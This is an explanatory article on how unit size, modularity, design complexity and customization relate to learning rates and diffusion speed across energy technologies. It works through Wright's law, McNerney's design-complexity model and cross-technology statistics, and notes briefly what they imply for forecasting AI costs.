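# Unit size and modularity as predictors of how fast technologies improve and spread

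## What unit size, modularity and learning rates are

Unit size is the capacity or cost of one item of a technology, such as a solar panel, a gas turbine or a nuclear reactor. Over the past decade or so, energy researchers have asked whether unit size helps explain why some technologies get cheaper quickly and others hardly at all. Several have found that technologies with small units get cheaper faster on average, though individual technologies vary widely.

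The finding matters for artificial intelligence because AI forecasters have to decide what to compare it with. Computing is the obvious precedent, and a favorable one. In the data for *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year for nearly four decades. But AI also needs factories and power stations, and their record is much less encouraging. For nuclear fission, *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), a study of future fusion costs, cites historical cost falls of 2% to 15% each time production doubled, as well as cases where costs rose. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) expected no fall in the cost of electricity from coal.

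AI includes units of very different sizes. Chips and running copies of a model are small, repeated units, while chip factories and gigawatt training clusters are very large ones. A gigawatt training cluster is a site where many thousands of chips work together, drawing about as much electricity as a large reactor produces. Forecasters often class AI as digital and expect it to follow computing, but one who sorts by unit size may expect some parts of AI to get cheaper much faster than others.

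### Granular and lumpy technologies

The terms "granular" and "lumpy" come from *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020). Granular technologies have small, cheap units and grow by adding more of them, while lumpy technologies have large, expensive, indivisible units and tend to grow by making each unit bigger. Technologies fall on a continuum between the two, with an electric bicycle near the granular end, a nuclear plant near the lumpy end, and a wind turbine somewhere between.

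Wilson and colleagues measure a technology's place on this spectrum in either megawatts or dollars per unit. They use the two measures interchangeably because the two are closely correlated. A line fitted to the two measures accounts for 84% of the variation in one of their two groups of technologies and 97% in the other.

What counts as a unit depends on the question being studied. In *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020) used the capacity of a single generating chain when a power station contains several. By that rule, a wind farm with a hundred 5-megawatt turbines has a unit size of 5 megawatts. If the whole farm were the unit, its size would be 500 megawatts. The turbine is the right unit for studying manufacturing cost, because the maker gains experience from each one, while the farm is the right unit for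 studying investment risk, because the bank lends against the whole farm.

### Size, modularity and mass production

Wilson and colleagues also describe granular technologies as "more modular or divisible", but their graphs measure only size and cost. Small size, modularity and mass production often occur together, and writers on the subject tend to conflate them, but each can occur without the others.

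The standard definition of modularity comes from Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark's book *Design Rules* (2000), and Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) adopt it in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*. A module is a unit whose parts are "powerfully connected among themselves" but only weakly connected to the parts of other units. Engineers can redesign one module without changing the others, as long as every module follows a common set of design rules. Flyvbjerg and colleagues treat modularity as a matter of degree, ranging from perfectly modular to fully bespoke, which means made once for one place. Their model case is solar power, in which repeated cells make a panel, repeated panels make an array, and repeated arrays make a farm. They class most nuclear plants and hydroelectric dams as bespoke.

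A product with thousands of parts can still be highly modular if changing one part affects few others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, call the extent of these effects design complexity and treat it as a property of the design, separate from its size. Designers cannot always make a system as modular as they would like. Whitney (2005), in *Physical Limits to Modularity*, argued that their freedom to divide a system into modules seems to depend on how much power it needs to operate. Designers of mechanical products often lack the freedom that chip designers have.

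Mass production depends on both volume and how the factory works. *Modular Mechanism Design Optimization in Large-Scale Systems with Manufacturing Cost Considerations* (2025) models the choice between making items one at a time and mass-producing them as two cost curves. Making items one at a time costs about the same per item at any volume. Mass production costs more per item at first, because the fixed setup cost is spread over few items, but becomes cheaper once output passes a break-even point. Small units make that point easier to reach. A gigawatt of solar capacity takes 2.5 million 400-watt panels, while a gigawatt of nuclear capacity may take a single reactor.

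Small unit size, mass production and modularity are only loosely linked. A pair of handmade English shoes, one of Flyvbjerg and colleagues' examples of bespoke work, is small but is neither mass-produced nor made of interchangeable modules. A steel nail is small and mass-produced, but it isn't modular because it is a single piece.

The large wind farm is the more important exception for forecasting. It is a lumpy investment that can cost as much as a conventional power station, but it consists of the same turbine repeated many times. In a study of 350 electricity projects, Wilson and colleagues found that the risk of cost overruns tended to rise with project size for hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants, and to fall with size for wind and solar plants. They attribute the wind and solar result to modular construction from standardized units. If that explanation is right, the size of the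 whole project matters less than whether its builders are repeating the same unit.

Even a lumpy plant can contain repeated parts. Engineers who estimate the cost of fusion power stations, none of which yet operates commercially, do not assume that the whole station will get cheaper at a single rate. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies cost reductions from experience to components that a factory could plausibly make in series, such as magnet modules and pulsed-power assemblies.

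### Wright's law and the learning rate

In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of what it cost to build airplanes. The labour cost of each airplane fell in a regular way as the total number built went up. Material costs fell as well, though *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) notes that they responded much less to accumulated experience. Later researchers found similar patterns in many other industries and named the relationship Wright's law:

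cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* sets how steeply cost falls. Cumulative production means everything made since the beginning, as opposed to this year's output. If cumulative production doubles, the new cost is the old cost times 2^(−b), and this holds whether the doubling is from 10 units to 20 or from a million to two million. The percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate:

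learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

McNerney and colleagues give 0.32 as a typical value of *b*. Since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8, the learning rate is about 20%, and the 200th item costs about 80% as much as the 100th. The 400th costs about 64% as much as the 100th, and the 800th about 51%. Each step brings the same proportional saving but takes twice as many items as the step before. When *b* is negative, cost rises as more is built, which is called negative learning.

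Some writers distinguish the experience curve from Wright's law. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) uses "experience curve" for any plot of cost against cumulative production, whatever its shape, and "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that the plot follows the formula above. The distinction is useful because anyone can draw the plot for any product, but the formula may not fit it.

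The learning rate also depends on which measure of cumulative output is on the horizontal axis. *From Sputnik to Starship* fits Wright's law to space launch and finds that a 1% increase in cumulative payload goes with a 0.34% fall in cost per kilogram. This is a learning rate of about 21%, which is ordinary even though the units are enormous, and it counts against any simple rule that the costs of large technologies do not fall with experience. But the study counts kilograms of payload capacity, not rockets, so the learning rate includes any savings from building bigger rockets as well as savings from practice.

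Analysts must also decide whose production to include. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. Where competing variants differ substantially in materials, design and supply chains, building one does little to make another cheaper. Adding up the production of all variants therefore overstates how much experience the makers of each one have.

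Modest differences in the learning rate compound into large differences in cost. Sweerts and colleagues consider a technology that grows from 1 megawatt of installed capacity to 1 terawatt, which they describe as a common expansion for successful energy technologies. That is a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings. At a learning rate of 4%, the last megawatt costs 0.96^20, or 44%, of what the first one did. At 20%, it costs 0.80^20, or a little over 1%. The last megawatt is therefore about 38 times as expensive at the lower rate as at the higher one. The total cost of building the terawatt differs by less, a factor of 25, because the early units cost much the same in both cases.

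### Decline per doubling and decline per year

Under Wright's law, a learning rate measures how much cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production, but it doesn't predict when the next doubling will come. If cumulative production grows at a steady yearly rate, the yearly rate of cost decline is roughly that growth rate multiplied by the exponent *b*.

If the cumulative capacity of the earlier technology with a 20% learning rate grows by 40% a year, capacity doubles about every two years, cost falls by about 10% a year, and capacity rises from a megawatt to a terawatt in about 41 years. If capacity grows by 10% a year, each doubling takes more than seven years, cost falls by 3% a year, and the same increase in capacity takes about 145 years. The learning rate and the final cost are the same in both cases.

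Real technologies differ just as widely. Lafond and colleagues estimated both quantities for 51 products, often using prices because figures for cost were unavailable. Converted into ordinary percentages, five of their estimates are:

| Technology | Years of data | Yearly growth of cumulative production | Learning rate | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 79% | 44% | 39% |
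| Laser diodes | 12 | 128% | 17% | 25% |
| Solar photovoltaics | 41 | 37% | 23% | 11% |
| Wind turbines | 19 | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| Aluminium | 17 | 6% | 17% | 1.5% |

Laser diodes and aluminium have the same learning rate, but laser diodes got cheaper by a quarter every year and aluminium by only about a sixtieth. This is because the cumulative output of laser diodes more than doubled each year, while that of aluminium took about twelve years to double. Production of wind turbines grew faster than that of solar panels, but each doubling saved so little that their cost fell slowly. Transistors had both a high learning rate and very fast growth in production. The speed at which computing improved therefore partly reflects how fast people bought it.

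A product can have a high learning rate and still barely improve. Lafond and colleagues estimate a rate of about 83% per doubling for milk, which improved by only 2% a year, using a measure of performance instead of cost. Much of the 83% is an artefact of how they estimated past production. Records seldom go back to a product's beginnings, so the researchers had to infer how much producers had made before the data start, and they note that this correction raises the estimated learning rate for slow-growing products.

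Nagy and colleagues tested several such formulas on 62 technologies. They found that information technologies improve faster than most but follow the same kind of curve as products like beer. They also found that production tends to grow exponentially. Where it does, cost falls almost as regularly with time as with production, and Wright's law forecast only slightly better than a generalized Moore's law, which assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year.

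### Diffusion time

How widely a technology spreads doesn't always track how much cheaper it gets, so spread needs its own measure. Wilson and colleagues use diffusion time, the number of years a technology takes to go from 1% to 50% of its market. Cars are small compared with power plants and are mass-produced by the million, yet they have the longest diffusion time in the sample because they spread along with changes in roads and in how people organized their lives. Nuclear power and flue gas desulphurization, which removes sulphur from power-station exhaust, spread under strong government support despite negative learning rates.

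Unit size may also affect spread in a way that has little to do with learning. A reactor has to be bought whole, but a household can buy a single solar panel, even while electricity from panels costs more than electricity from the grid. Wilson and colleagues argue more generally that when the absolute price of a unit is low, more buyers can raise the money.

Still, improvement and spread reinforce each other. Each sale adds to cumulative production, which gives makers experience and lowers cost, and the lower cost attracts more buyers. Lafond and colleagues leave this second effect out of their model, but acknowledge that a fall in price should raise production where demand responds to price. A technology that starts to spread for some unrelated reason, such as a subsidy or a low purchase price, can therefore fall in cost rapidly each year even if its learning rate is ordinary.

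## Theory: why small or modular technologies might improve faster

### Building bigger or building more

A company that needs a thousand times the capacity of its prototype can build one unit a thousand times as large or a thousand copies of the prototype. Either approach should lower the cost per unit of capacity. The savings from making each unit larger are called unit scale economies, and the savings from making many identical units are called economies of numbers.

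Engineers usually estimate unit scale economies with a power law:

cost of one unit = a × (size)^s

Here *a* is the cost of a unit of size 1. When the exponent *s* is below 1, cost rises more slowly than size. *Rescaling Capital* (Dahlgren 2014), a doctoral thesis on small industrial equipment, gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the usual range for *s*, which is why engineers speak of the "two-thirds rule" or the "0.7 rule".

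A unit N times larger than the prototype costs N^s times as much, so its cost per megawatt is N^(s−1) times the prototype's. If a company instead builds N copies of the prototype, then under Wright's law the last copy costs N^(−b) times as much as the first. The large unit and the last copy cost the same per megawatt when b = 1 − s. This requires a learning rate (the percentage fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production) of about 24% if s is 0.6, 19% if it is 0.7 and 13% if it is 0.8.

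*Small Modular Infrastructure* (Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues, 2013) argued that industry has reached this tie. Göçmen's 2014 thesis, *Infrastructure Scaling and Pricing*, which includes a chapter based on that paper, cites an average learning rate of 19% across 22 industries geared to mass production. That rate matches an *s* of 0.7 almost exactly. But the result is sensitive to *s*. With N at 1,000 and a learning rate of 19%, a megawatt of the large unit costs half as much as a megawatt of the last small copy if *s* is 0.6, and twice as much if *s* is 0.8.

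The tie also holds only for the last copy, but the company has to pay for all of them. Suppose *s* is 0.7. The large unit and the thousandth small copy then each cost 12.6% as much per megawatt as the prototype. The earlier copies cost more, so the whole batch averages about 18%, and the small units cost about 42% more in total than the large one. Göçmen's formula for the total includes this difference as a factor of 1/(1 − b), which drops out in a comparison of exponents alone. To match the large unit's total cost, the thousand small units would need a learning rate of about 22%.

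The argument so far assumes that only small units become cheaper with experience. If large units have the same learning rate, then for any given total capacity the cost of the latest megawatt is proportional to (unit size)^(s − 1 + b). When b = 1 − s, the exponent is zero and unit size makes no difference. Small units cost less to build if b is greater than 1 − s, or if they have a higher learning rate than large ones. Dahlgren's survey of published estimates found average learning rates of 20.5% for small technologies and 10.8% for large ones, so the rates do seem to differ, and a theory has to explain why.

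### Where the savings from size come from

*Scale, Scope and the Reuse of Knowledge* (1999) gives four explanations for economies of scale: the division of labour, larger and more specialized machines, overheads spread over more output, and geometry. Not all of them require large units. A factory that makes small panels can employ thousands of people in specialized jobs and spread its design costs over millions of panels. Similarly, Dahlgren points out that a company can get the savings of a single site, such as shared security and administration, by installing many small units there.

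Geometry is the explanation most closely tied to unit size. Doubling every dimension of a tank gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface area. If capacity depends on volume and cost depends on the material in the walls, cost rises in proportion to capacity to the power of two-thirds, close to the relationship engineers observe.

Dahlgren argues that this explanation is wrong, although the savings are real. At the same internal pressure, a tank twice as large in every dimension needs walls twice as thick, so eight times the volume takes eight times the steel. A structure's weight also grows faster than the strength of its supports, which is why an elephant's bones are thicker in proportion to its body than a mouse's. Builders can use lighter and stronger materials, such as carbon fibre in wind turbines, but these are expensive.

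Dahlgren attributes the savings from larger units mainly to overheads and to inputs that can't be divided. Planning, design, control and monitoring cost about the same for a large unit as for a somewhat smaller one. If that is right, manufacturers of small units can recover part of the savings by designing a standard product once and selling it many times. But each copy may still need its own sensors and controls.

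The argument from geometry is stronger for running costs. A hot tank loses heat through its surface but stores it in its volume, so a large tank loses a smaller share of its heat. In a turbine, friction grows with the circumference while power grows with the area. Dahlgren's data on American power plants show such an effect. After adjusting for fuel cost, age and other factors, doubling a generator's size was associated with an efficiency gain of about 3.5% for coal plants and 6% for combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine. These gains are proportional, so a coal plant that was 35% efficient would become about 36% efficient. Gas turbines and nuclear plants showed no clear gain.

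Large units lose some of this advantage when demand varies. One large generator has to run below its most efficient output when demand is low, whereas the operator of many small ones can turn some off and run the rest at full efficiency. Boilers and turbines become less efficient as they shrink, but a smaller electronic component can do the same switching with less waste heat.

A large unit also has the advantage of not needing to be connected to a thousand others. Göçmen says the comparison between building larger units and building more of them holds only if combining the separate outputs costs little. Suppose each small unit in the earlier example needs a connection that costs 5% as much as the first unit, and that this cost doesn't fall with experience. The average cost per megawatt rises from 18% of the prototype's to 23%, compared with 12.6% for the large unit. As the company builds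 more copies, connections take up a larger share of its spending.

Coordinating units can be harder still. A thousand solar panels can feed one cable without affecting each other much. A thousand units that all had to work directly with one another would form 499,500 pairs to connect. Few real systems connect every pair, but units that must exchange results as they work, such as chips in an AI training cluster, need much more than a common cable.

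### Labour, automation and the timing of investment

Doubling the size of a generator seldom doubles the number of operators it needs. Dahlgren and Göçmen treat this saving in labour as the main operating advantage of large plants, and argue that cheap automation can remove it.

Göçmen and Dahlgren both tested the idea in their theses, using 2010 operating data from plants with about a quarter of American generating capacity. They estimated how running costs changed with generator size, holding constant factors such as fuel cost, age and how heavily each plant was used. Göçmen found that larger generators were cheaper to run for nuclear plants and gas turbines, while Dahlgren found this for coal plants, combined-cycle plants and gas turbines. Once they subtracted labour costs, neither found a statistically significant saving from size for any of the four types.

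This support is weaker than it may seem. Subtracting wages reduced Dahlgren's estimate of the saving for gas turbines by only about half, and left it too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The nuclear sample had only 30 observations. Neither thesis had data on actual wages, so both multiplied head counts by average pay. Most importantly, subtracting wages assumes that automation is free. Dahlgren acknowledges that automation adds to the fixed cost of each unit, and that very small generators, in the kilowatt range, would have prohibitive labour costs without it.

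Some industries have already moved in this direction. Chlorine is dangerous to transport, so several companies sell small factory-built plants that make it where customers need it. AkzoNobel, a chemical company, designed its version to run by remote control with no staff on site. Göçmen also cites the supercomputer market, which collapsed in the mid-1990s when using large numbers of mass-produced personal computer processors became a cheaper way to get the same computing power. The switch was sudden because buyers had little reason to change until the small units were cheaper.

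Dahlgren compares a car engine with the generating unit of a power plant. Both turn fuel into motion, and at their best they are similarly efficient, but the engine costs about $10 per kilowatt and the power plant about $1,000. Mass production surely accounts for some of that difference, but so does durability. A car that covers 150,000 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour has run its engine for 5,000 hours, or about seven months of continuous operation, while a power plant has to last for decades.

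Small units also let a buyer wait. Göçmen models a utility whose demand each year either rises by one step or stays the same. It can build enough capacity for *n* steps as soon as demand first rises, or add one step at a time. If capacity costs the same per megawatt either way, the expected cost of building in steps, as a share of the cost of building everything at once, is:

(1/n) × (1 + p/r) × (1 − (p/(p + r))^n)

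*p* is the yearly chance that demand rises, and *r* is the discount rate, or how much less a payment counts for each year it is delayed. With ten steps, a 50% chance of growth each year and a discount rate of 10%, the result is about 0.5. Small units could therefore cost almost twice as much per megawatt and still be the better purchase.

American utilities learned the value of waiting when growth in electricity demand began to slow in the early 1970s. They had planned for it to continue at about 7% a year. Coal and nuclear plants took seven to ten years or more to plan and build, and many were too far along to abandon, so the utilities ended up with expensive capacity they did not need. The model leaves out these delays by assuming that units of both sizes can start work immediately. Including them would generally strengthen the case for small units.

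Reliability is another advantage of small units. If one of a thousand generators fails, the operator loses a thousandth of the output, whereas the owner of one large generator needs a spare or a backup supply.

### How connections between parts slow improvement

Buyers may prefer small units for all these reasons, and more sales would bring more experience. But none of them explains why cost should fall by a larger percentage each time production doubles. McNerney and colleagues offer an explanation that depends on how a design fits together. Their model represents a technology as a set of parts, each with a cost, and improves it by repeated trial and error:

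1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find all the parts whose costs depend on it, including the part itself.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the changes if the total cost of those parts falls, and otherwise discard them.

A "part" can also be a step in a production process, such as moving a box across a room. A factory might use a conveyor belt for this step instead of a forklift. If the belt needs a different kind of box, switching is worthwhile only when the belt and new boxes together cost less than the forklift and old boxes.

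The simplest case is a part that affects nothing else. Suppose each attempt to improve the part gives it a new cost between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. One attempt in ten will lower the cost if it is now 0.1, but only one in twenty if it is 0.05. Each success halves the cost on average, but halving the cost doubles the number of attempts needed for the next success. In the long run, doubling the total number of attempts halves the cost, which is a learning rate of 50%.

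Now suppose that changing one part means changing three, each of which costs 0.1. The new versions have to total less than 0.3, and the chance of this is 0.3³/6, or about 1 in 220. Halving all three costs makes the next success eight times rarer, where for the isolated part it was only twice as rare. With ten connected parts, halving their costs makes success 1,024 times rarer. McNerney and colleagues show that cost still follows Wright's law in the long run, with the number of attempts in place of cumulative production and an exponent of:

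b = 1/(γd*)

The symbol γ stands for how hard it is to improve a single part. A higher value means that cheaper versions become rare more quickly as the cost falls, and the examples above have a γ of 1. The symbol d* is the design complexity. If every part affects the same number of parts, counting itself, d* is that number. With γ at 1, the formula gives:

| Design complexity (d*) | Exponent (b) | Learning rate | Cost after a thousandfold increase in attempts |
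|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% of the earlier cost |
| 3 | 0.33 | 21% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 7% | 50% |

A learning rate of about 20%, which is common in practice, is what the model gives when γ times d* is about 3.

In most real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few. For each part, the model therefore finds the smallest group of parts that someone could change together to improve it. The design complexity of the whole technology is the size of that group for the part that is hardest to improve. That part becomes a bottleneck because the easier parts keep getting cheaper until it makes up nearly all of the remaining cost.

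One of the paper's simulations has seven parts. Six of them can improve through changes to one or two parts at a time, but the seventh improves only when four parts change together. The resulting learning rate is 16%. It would be at least 29% if all seven parts were as easy to improve as the first six.

Bottlenecks also explain why some technologies improve in jumps. When a single part accounts for most of the cost, the total hardly changes while attempts to improve that part fail, then drops sharply when one succeeds. When several parts are equally hard to improve, the improvements come at different times and the total falls more smoothly. A long period without progress may therefore mean a technology has one hard problem left, and a forecaster who fits a smooth curve to its past will probably get the timing of further progress wrong.

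In this highly simplified model, inventors search at random and remember nothing, whereas real engineers use science and past experience. The connections between parts never change, although redesigning them is one of the main ways to improve a product, and materials have no minimum cost. d* is also hard to measure because it depends on how the analyst divides a technology into parts. A car's electrical system, for example, could count as one part or as hundreds. McNerney and colleagues proposed comparing the design complexity of real technologies with their historical learning rates, but they didn't do so in their paper. Their result is best read as a reason to expect tightly connected designs to improve slowly, with little confidence in the exact percentages.

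### More attempts and faster attempts

In this model, adding parts lengthens the early period in which cost falls slowly, but it does not change the long-run learning rate. A design with a thousand parts eventually improves at the same rate as one with ten, provided that each part affects the same small number of others in both designs.

Unit size has a more complicated effect. Suppose each unit built counts as one attempt at improvement. A technology whose units are a thousand times smaller then gets a thousand times as many attempts from the same total capacity. With a typical *b* of 0.32, its cost relative to its starting point is about one-ninth of what it would be with the larger units. Technologies with small units therefore reach a low cost after much less total investment.

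Repetition alone doesn't explain the finding that small technologies have higher learning rates. Doubling total capacity doubles the number of attempts whether the units are panels or power stations, and with the same *b* each technology gets 20% cheaper. On a graph of cost against capacity with logarithmic scales, the two technologies would be parallel lines, with the small one's line lower.

There is one exception, which comes from the early period of slow improvement. The model's full formula for cost after *t* attempts is:

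cost = starting cost × (1 + t/t₀)^(−b)

The constant t₀ sets how long the early period lasts, and it is larger for designs with more parts. When *t* equals t₀, cost is falling with an exponent of half *b*, so a technology with an eventual learning rate of 20% would appear to have a rate of just over 10%. Builders of a large, complex technology may have completed only a few hundred units, which might not be enough to get past this stage. Its measured learning rate would then be too low for predicting costs in the distant future, though it may be accurate for the next few decades.

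Counting every unit as an attempt also overstates the advantage of small technologies, because a factory that makes a million identical panels has tried only one design. An attempt happens when someone changes the product or the process and finds out whether the change worked, so the time between attempts may matter more than the number of units.

Tobias Schmidt, who studies energy technology at ETH Zurich, explained to Roberts in the podcast interview *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* why improvements take longer to test in huge plants than on a production line. Engineers who think of an improvement to a huge plant can try it only in the next plant, and if it fails, they have to wait for the one after that. On a production line, they can make a change, see the result and try again. Starting ten plants at once doesn't solve the problem, because all ten will share any mistake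 that can't be found until a plant is finished.

Faster iteration, unlike repetition, can raise the learning rate itself. For example, two technologies might each double their cumulative production every four years, with each new generation costing 5% less than the last. The one with one-year generations would go through four generations per doubling and have a learning rate of about 19%, while the one with eight-year generations would go through only half a generation and have a learning rate of about 2.5%.

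This example assumes that each generation brings the same saving however long it takes. If engineers could use the eight years to collect eight years' worth of improvements, the slow technology would lose nothing in the long run. Iteration speed therefore matters less when engineers can learn more before a unit is finished, for example by testing changes on a computer or a small model.

Long gaps in production also hinder learning because people forget. Göçmen notes that cost savings can reverse after an extended break, and Dahlgren adds that staff leave and take their experience with them. Factories generally produce small units steadily, which keeps the same people at work and lets them adopt better materials and tools as these appear. Forgetting would lower a large technology's learning rate even if its design were no more complex than a small one's.

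Technologies with small units can often be iterated on quickly, but not always. A pill is tiny and mass-produced, yet a new drug has to go through years of clinical trials before its makers know whether it works. A forecast based on unit size would therefore greatly overestimate how fast drugs improve.

### Design complexity and customization

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, combine design complexity with customization, which is how far each unit must be adapted to its site or user. They reviewed the learning rates of 12 low-carbon technologies and proposed a grid with three levels on each axis. In their conversation with Roberts, they placed a number of technologies on one axis or both:

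| Level | Design complexity | Need for customization |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Simple: solar modules, LED lamps | Standardized: solar modules |
| Middle | Design-intensive: cars, wind turbines | Mass-customized: rooftop solar systems, recent wind turbines |
| High | Complex: nuclear plants, combined-cycle gas plants | Customized: building retrofits, nuclear plants, biomass plants with carbon capture |

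They expect the fastest learning from technologies that are both simple and standardized, the slowest from those at the highest level of either complexity or customization, and intermediate rates from the rest. Nuclear plants and biomass plants with carbon capture are at the highest level of both.

Schmidt judges a technology's complexity by whether changing one component means changing many others, and whether engineers know how to change them. This is close to the idea behind McNerney's model. By this test a phone is simpler than a wind turbine, even though it is full of components. A phone's owner can fit a larger battery of the same voltage without changing anything else, but a turbine fitted with longer blades would eventually break unless engineers redesigned the rest of it.

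Complexity and customization slow learning in different ways. According to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020), a summary from Malhotra's university, engineers find highly complex technologies extremely hard to simulate or test in a laboratory. They have to learn from plants in operation, so slow iteration hinders these technologies most. Customization makes experience from one project less useful for the next. Building a biomass plant for one kind of fuel may teach engineers little about building one for another. The builders of a customized technology therefore have less relevant experience than their cumulative production suggests.

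Schmidt later added a qualification, telling Roberts that in work the researchers had not yet published, high learning rates seemed to require some complexity in manufacturing. Solar modules are simple products, but making them takes hundreds of steps, and most of the savings came from improving those steps, for example by cutting silicon into thinner slices with less waste. A stone axe is also simple, but making one takes perhaps five steps, which leaves little to improve. A need for complexity does not fit easily with McNerney's model, in which the number of steps has no effect on the long-run rate. However, the model has no minimum cost, so improvements never run out. Makers of a real product can run out of improvements, and probably will sooner if there are only a few steps.

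A technology's place on the grid can change. Early wind turbines varied widely from site to site, but manufacturers gradually settled on standard platforms and adapted only certain features, such as blade coatings for cold or desert climates. Schmidt sees small modular reactors as an attempt to move nuclear power in the same direction. Malhotra warned against standardizing too early, since a standard can lock in a poor design. The industry may then become very efficient at producing that design.

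The grid's main weakness is that Malhotra and Schmidt devised it to explain learning rates that researchers had already measured. Someone who knows that solar power got cheap quickly may find it easier to see a solar module as simple. Malhotra and Schmidt called for replicable ways to place technologies on both axes. They have since tried to measure complexity from the text of patents, but customization has proved harder to measure.

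A rough grid can still improve on the comparisons forecasters make without one. Schmidt complained that most studies of direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, borrowed the learning rate of solar panels, about 20% to 25%. He thought the capture machines would never be small and mass-produced like panels. In his view, forecasters could use the grid to judge whether to expect a rate nearer 10% or 20%, but not to distinguish 12% from 15%.

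The grid's axes are complexity and customization, not unit size. Large plants tend to be complex and customized, so sorting by size will often give the same forecast as the grid. The forecasts differ for retrofitting houses to save energy. Sorting by size would predict fast learning, because each job is small and cheap compared with a power station and there are millions of houses to practice on. The grid predicts slow learning because every house is different.

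## Cross-technology statistics on unit size, cost decline and spread

Most of the statistical work tests unit size, because a technology's capacity or price is much easier to look up than its complexity or need for customization. The main evidence comes from two papers published in the spring of 2020. Samadi had already reviewed 67 studies of learning rates, and according to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), the review found that small-scale ways of generating electricity, such as wind and solar, tended to have higher rates than coal and nuclear plants.

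### Learning rates of 41 energy technologies

Sweerts and colleagues collected published learning rates for 41 energy technologies and estimated the unit size of each in megawatts. When they found several rates for one technology, they used either the average or the rate that covered the longest period. They also grouped the technologies by use:

| Category | Number of technologies | Average learning rate (95% confidence interval) | Lowest and highest |
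|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, such as appliances, heating and vehicles | 18 | 20% (15% to 25%) | 6% and 39% |
| Storage, such as batteries and fuel cells | 11 | 14% (9% to 19%) | −2% and 30% |
| Supply, such as power plants | 12 | 10% (6% to 14%) | 3% and 23% |
| All | 41 | 16% (13% to 19%) | −2% and 39% |

A line fitted to the learning rates of all 41 technologies falls by 1.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in unit size. It gives learning rates above 17% for units smaller than 10 kilowatts, 11% to 17% for units between 10 kilowatts and 100 megawatts, and below 11% for larger ones. These figures are values on the fitted line, not averages of the technologies in each band.

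The extremes of the sample fit the pattern well. Pumped hydroelectric storage and hydroelectric generation had the largest units and the lowest rates, at −2% and 1% respectively. (The 1% is from the paper's text, but its summary table gives a minimum of 3% for supply technologies.) Of the ten technologies with rates above 20%, eight were demand technologies. The other two, solar panels and the lithium-ion batteries used in electronics, have much smaller units than others in their categories.

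Sweerts and colleagues calculate that if the gap between rates of 17% and 11% lasted through a millionfold expansion, the technology with the lower rate would end up more than four times as expensive and require more than three times the total investment.

But the line predicts the learning rate of any single technology poorly. Unit size accounts for only 22% of the variation in learning rates (R² = 0.22). The confidence interval around the overall average implies that learning rates in the sample have a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points, and knowing the unit size reduces the typical error only to a little over 8. For a new technology with 10-kilowatt units, the line predicts a learning rate of 17%, with a reasonable 95% range of about 0% to 34%. For one with 100-megawatt units, the range is about −6% to 28%.

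If the scatter around the line follows a bell curve, these ranges overlap so much that the smaller technology would have the higher learning rate only about 70% of the time. The line is even less useful for comparing technologies of similar size. The predicted gap in learning rates is smaller than the typical error unless unit sizes differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

Sorting technologies into demand, storage and supply predicts learning rates about as well as unit size does. Judging from the averages and confidence intervals in the table, these categories account for roughly a fifth of the variation. Demand technologies tend to have the smallest units, so part of the apparent effect of size could come from some other difference between appliances and power plants. Sweerts and colleagues fitted a separate line to each category and acknowledge that the results cast some doubt on comparisons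 across categories.

Sweerts and colleagues found little or no relation between the amount of capacity already installed and the learning rate, so small technologies don't seem to have higher learning rates merely because less of them has been built. But the published rates came from studies that used different methods, covered technologies at different stages of maturity, and often left unclear what had caused costs to fall. Sweerts and colleagues concluded that researchers must resolve these issues before they can reliably infer a new technology's learning rate from its physical characteristics.

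### Nine outcomes for granular and lumpy technologies

Wilson and colleagues asked a broader question: which technologies could help cut carbon emissions quickly? They compared unit size or unit cost with nine outcomes, using a different sample of energy technologies for each:

| Outcome | Pattern for technologies with smaller or cheaper units | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion time | Shorter | 0.22 |
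| Conventional learning rate | Higher | 0.33 |
| Descaled learning rate | Higher | 0.33 |
| Technical lifetime | Shorter | 0.80 |
| Number of parts | Fewer | 0.77 |
| Potential for efficiency savings | Larger | 0.35 |
| Jobs per unit of energy | More | 0.78 |
| Return to society on public research | Higher | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| Equality of access | More equal, but not statistically significant | 0.26 to 0.64 |

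The conventional learning rate is the fall in cost per doubling of total capacity. The descaled rate is the fall per doubling of the number of units, after removing savings from making each unit bigger. Both rates have the same R² with unit size, which suggests the relationship isn't just a by-product of large technologies growing larger. However, the reported fit and significance level imply that the descaled result comes from only about 15 technologies, compared with about 31 for the conventional rate and 35 for diffusion time.

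The learning results support those of Sweerts and colleagues but are not fully independent of them. Both groups studied energy technologies, and their samples share well-known cases such as nuclear power.

Unit cost predicts how long a technology lasts and how many parts it has much better than it predicts how quickly the technology improves or spreads. This is unsurprising, since expensive equipment usually has more parts and buyers expect it to last. Wilson and colleagues counted parts only for end-use technologies, those that consumers and businesses use directly. Part counts also don't measure design complexity, which determines the long-run learning rate in McNerney and colleagues' model.

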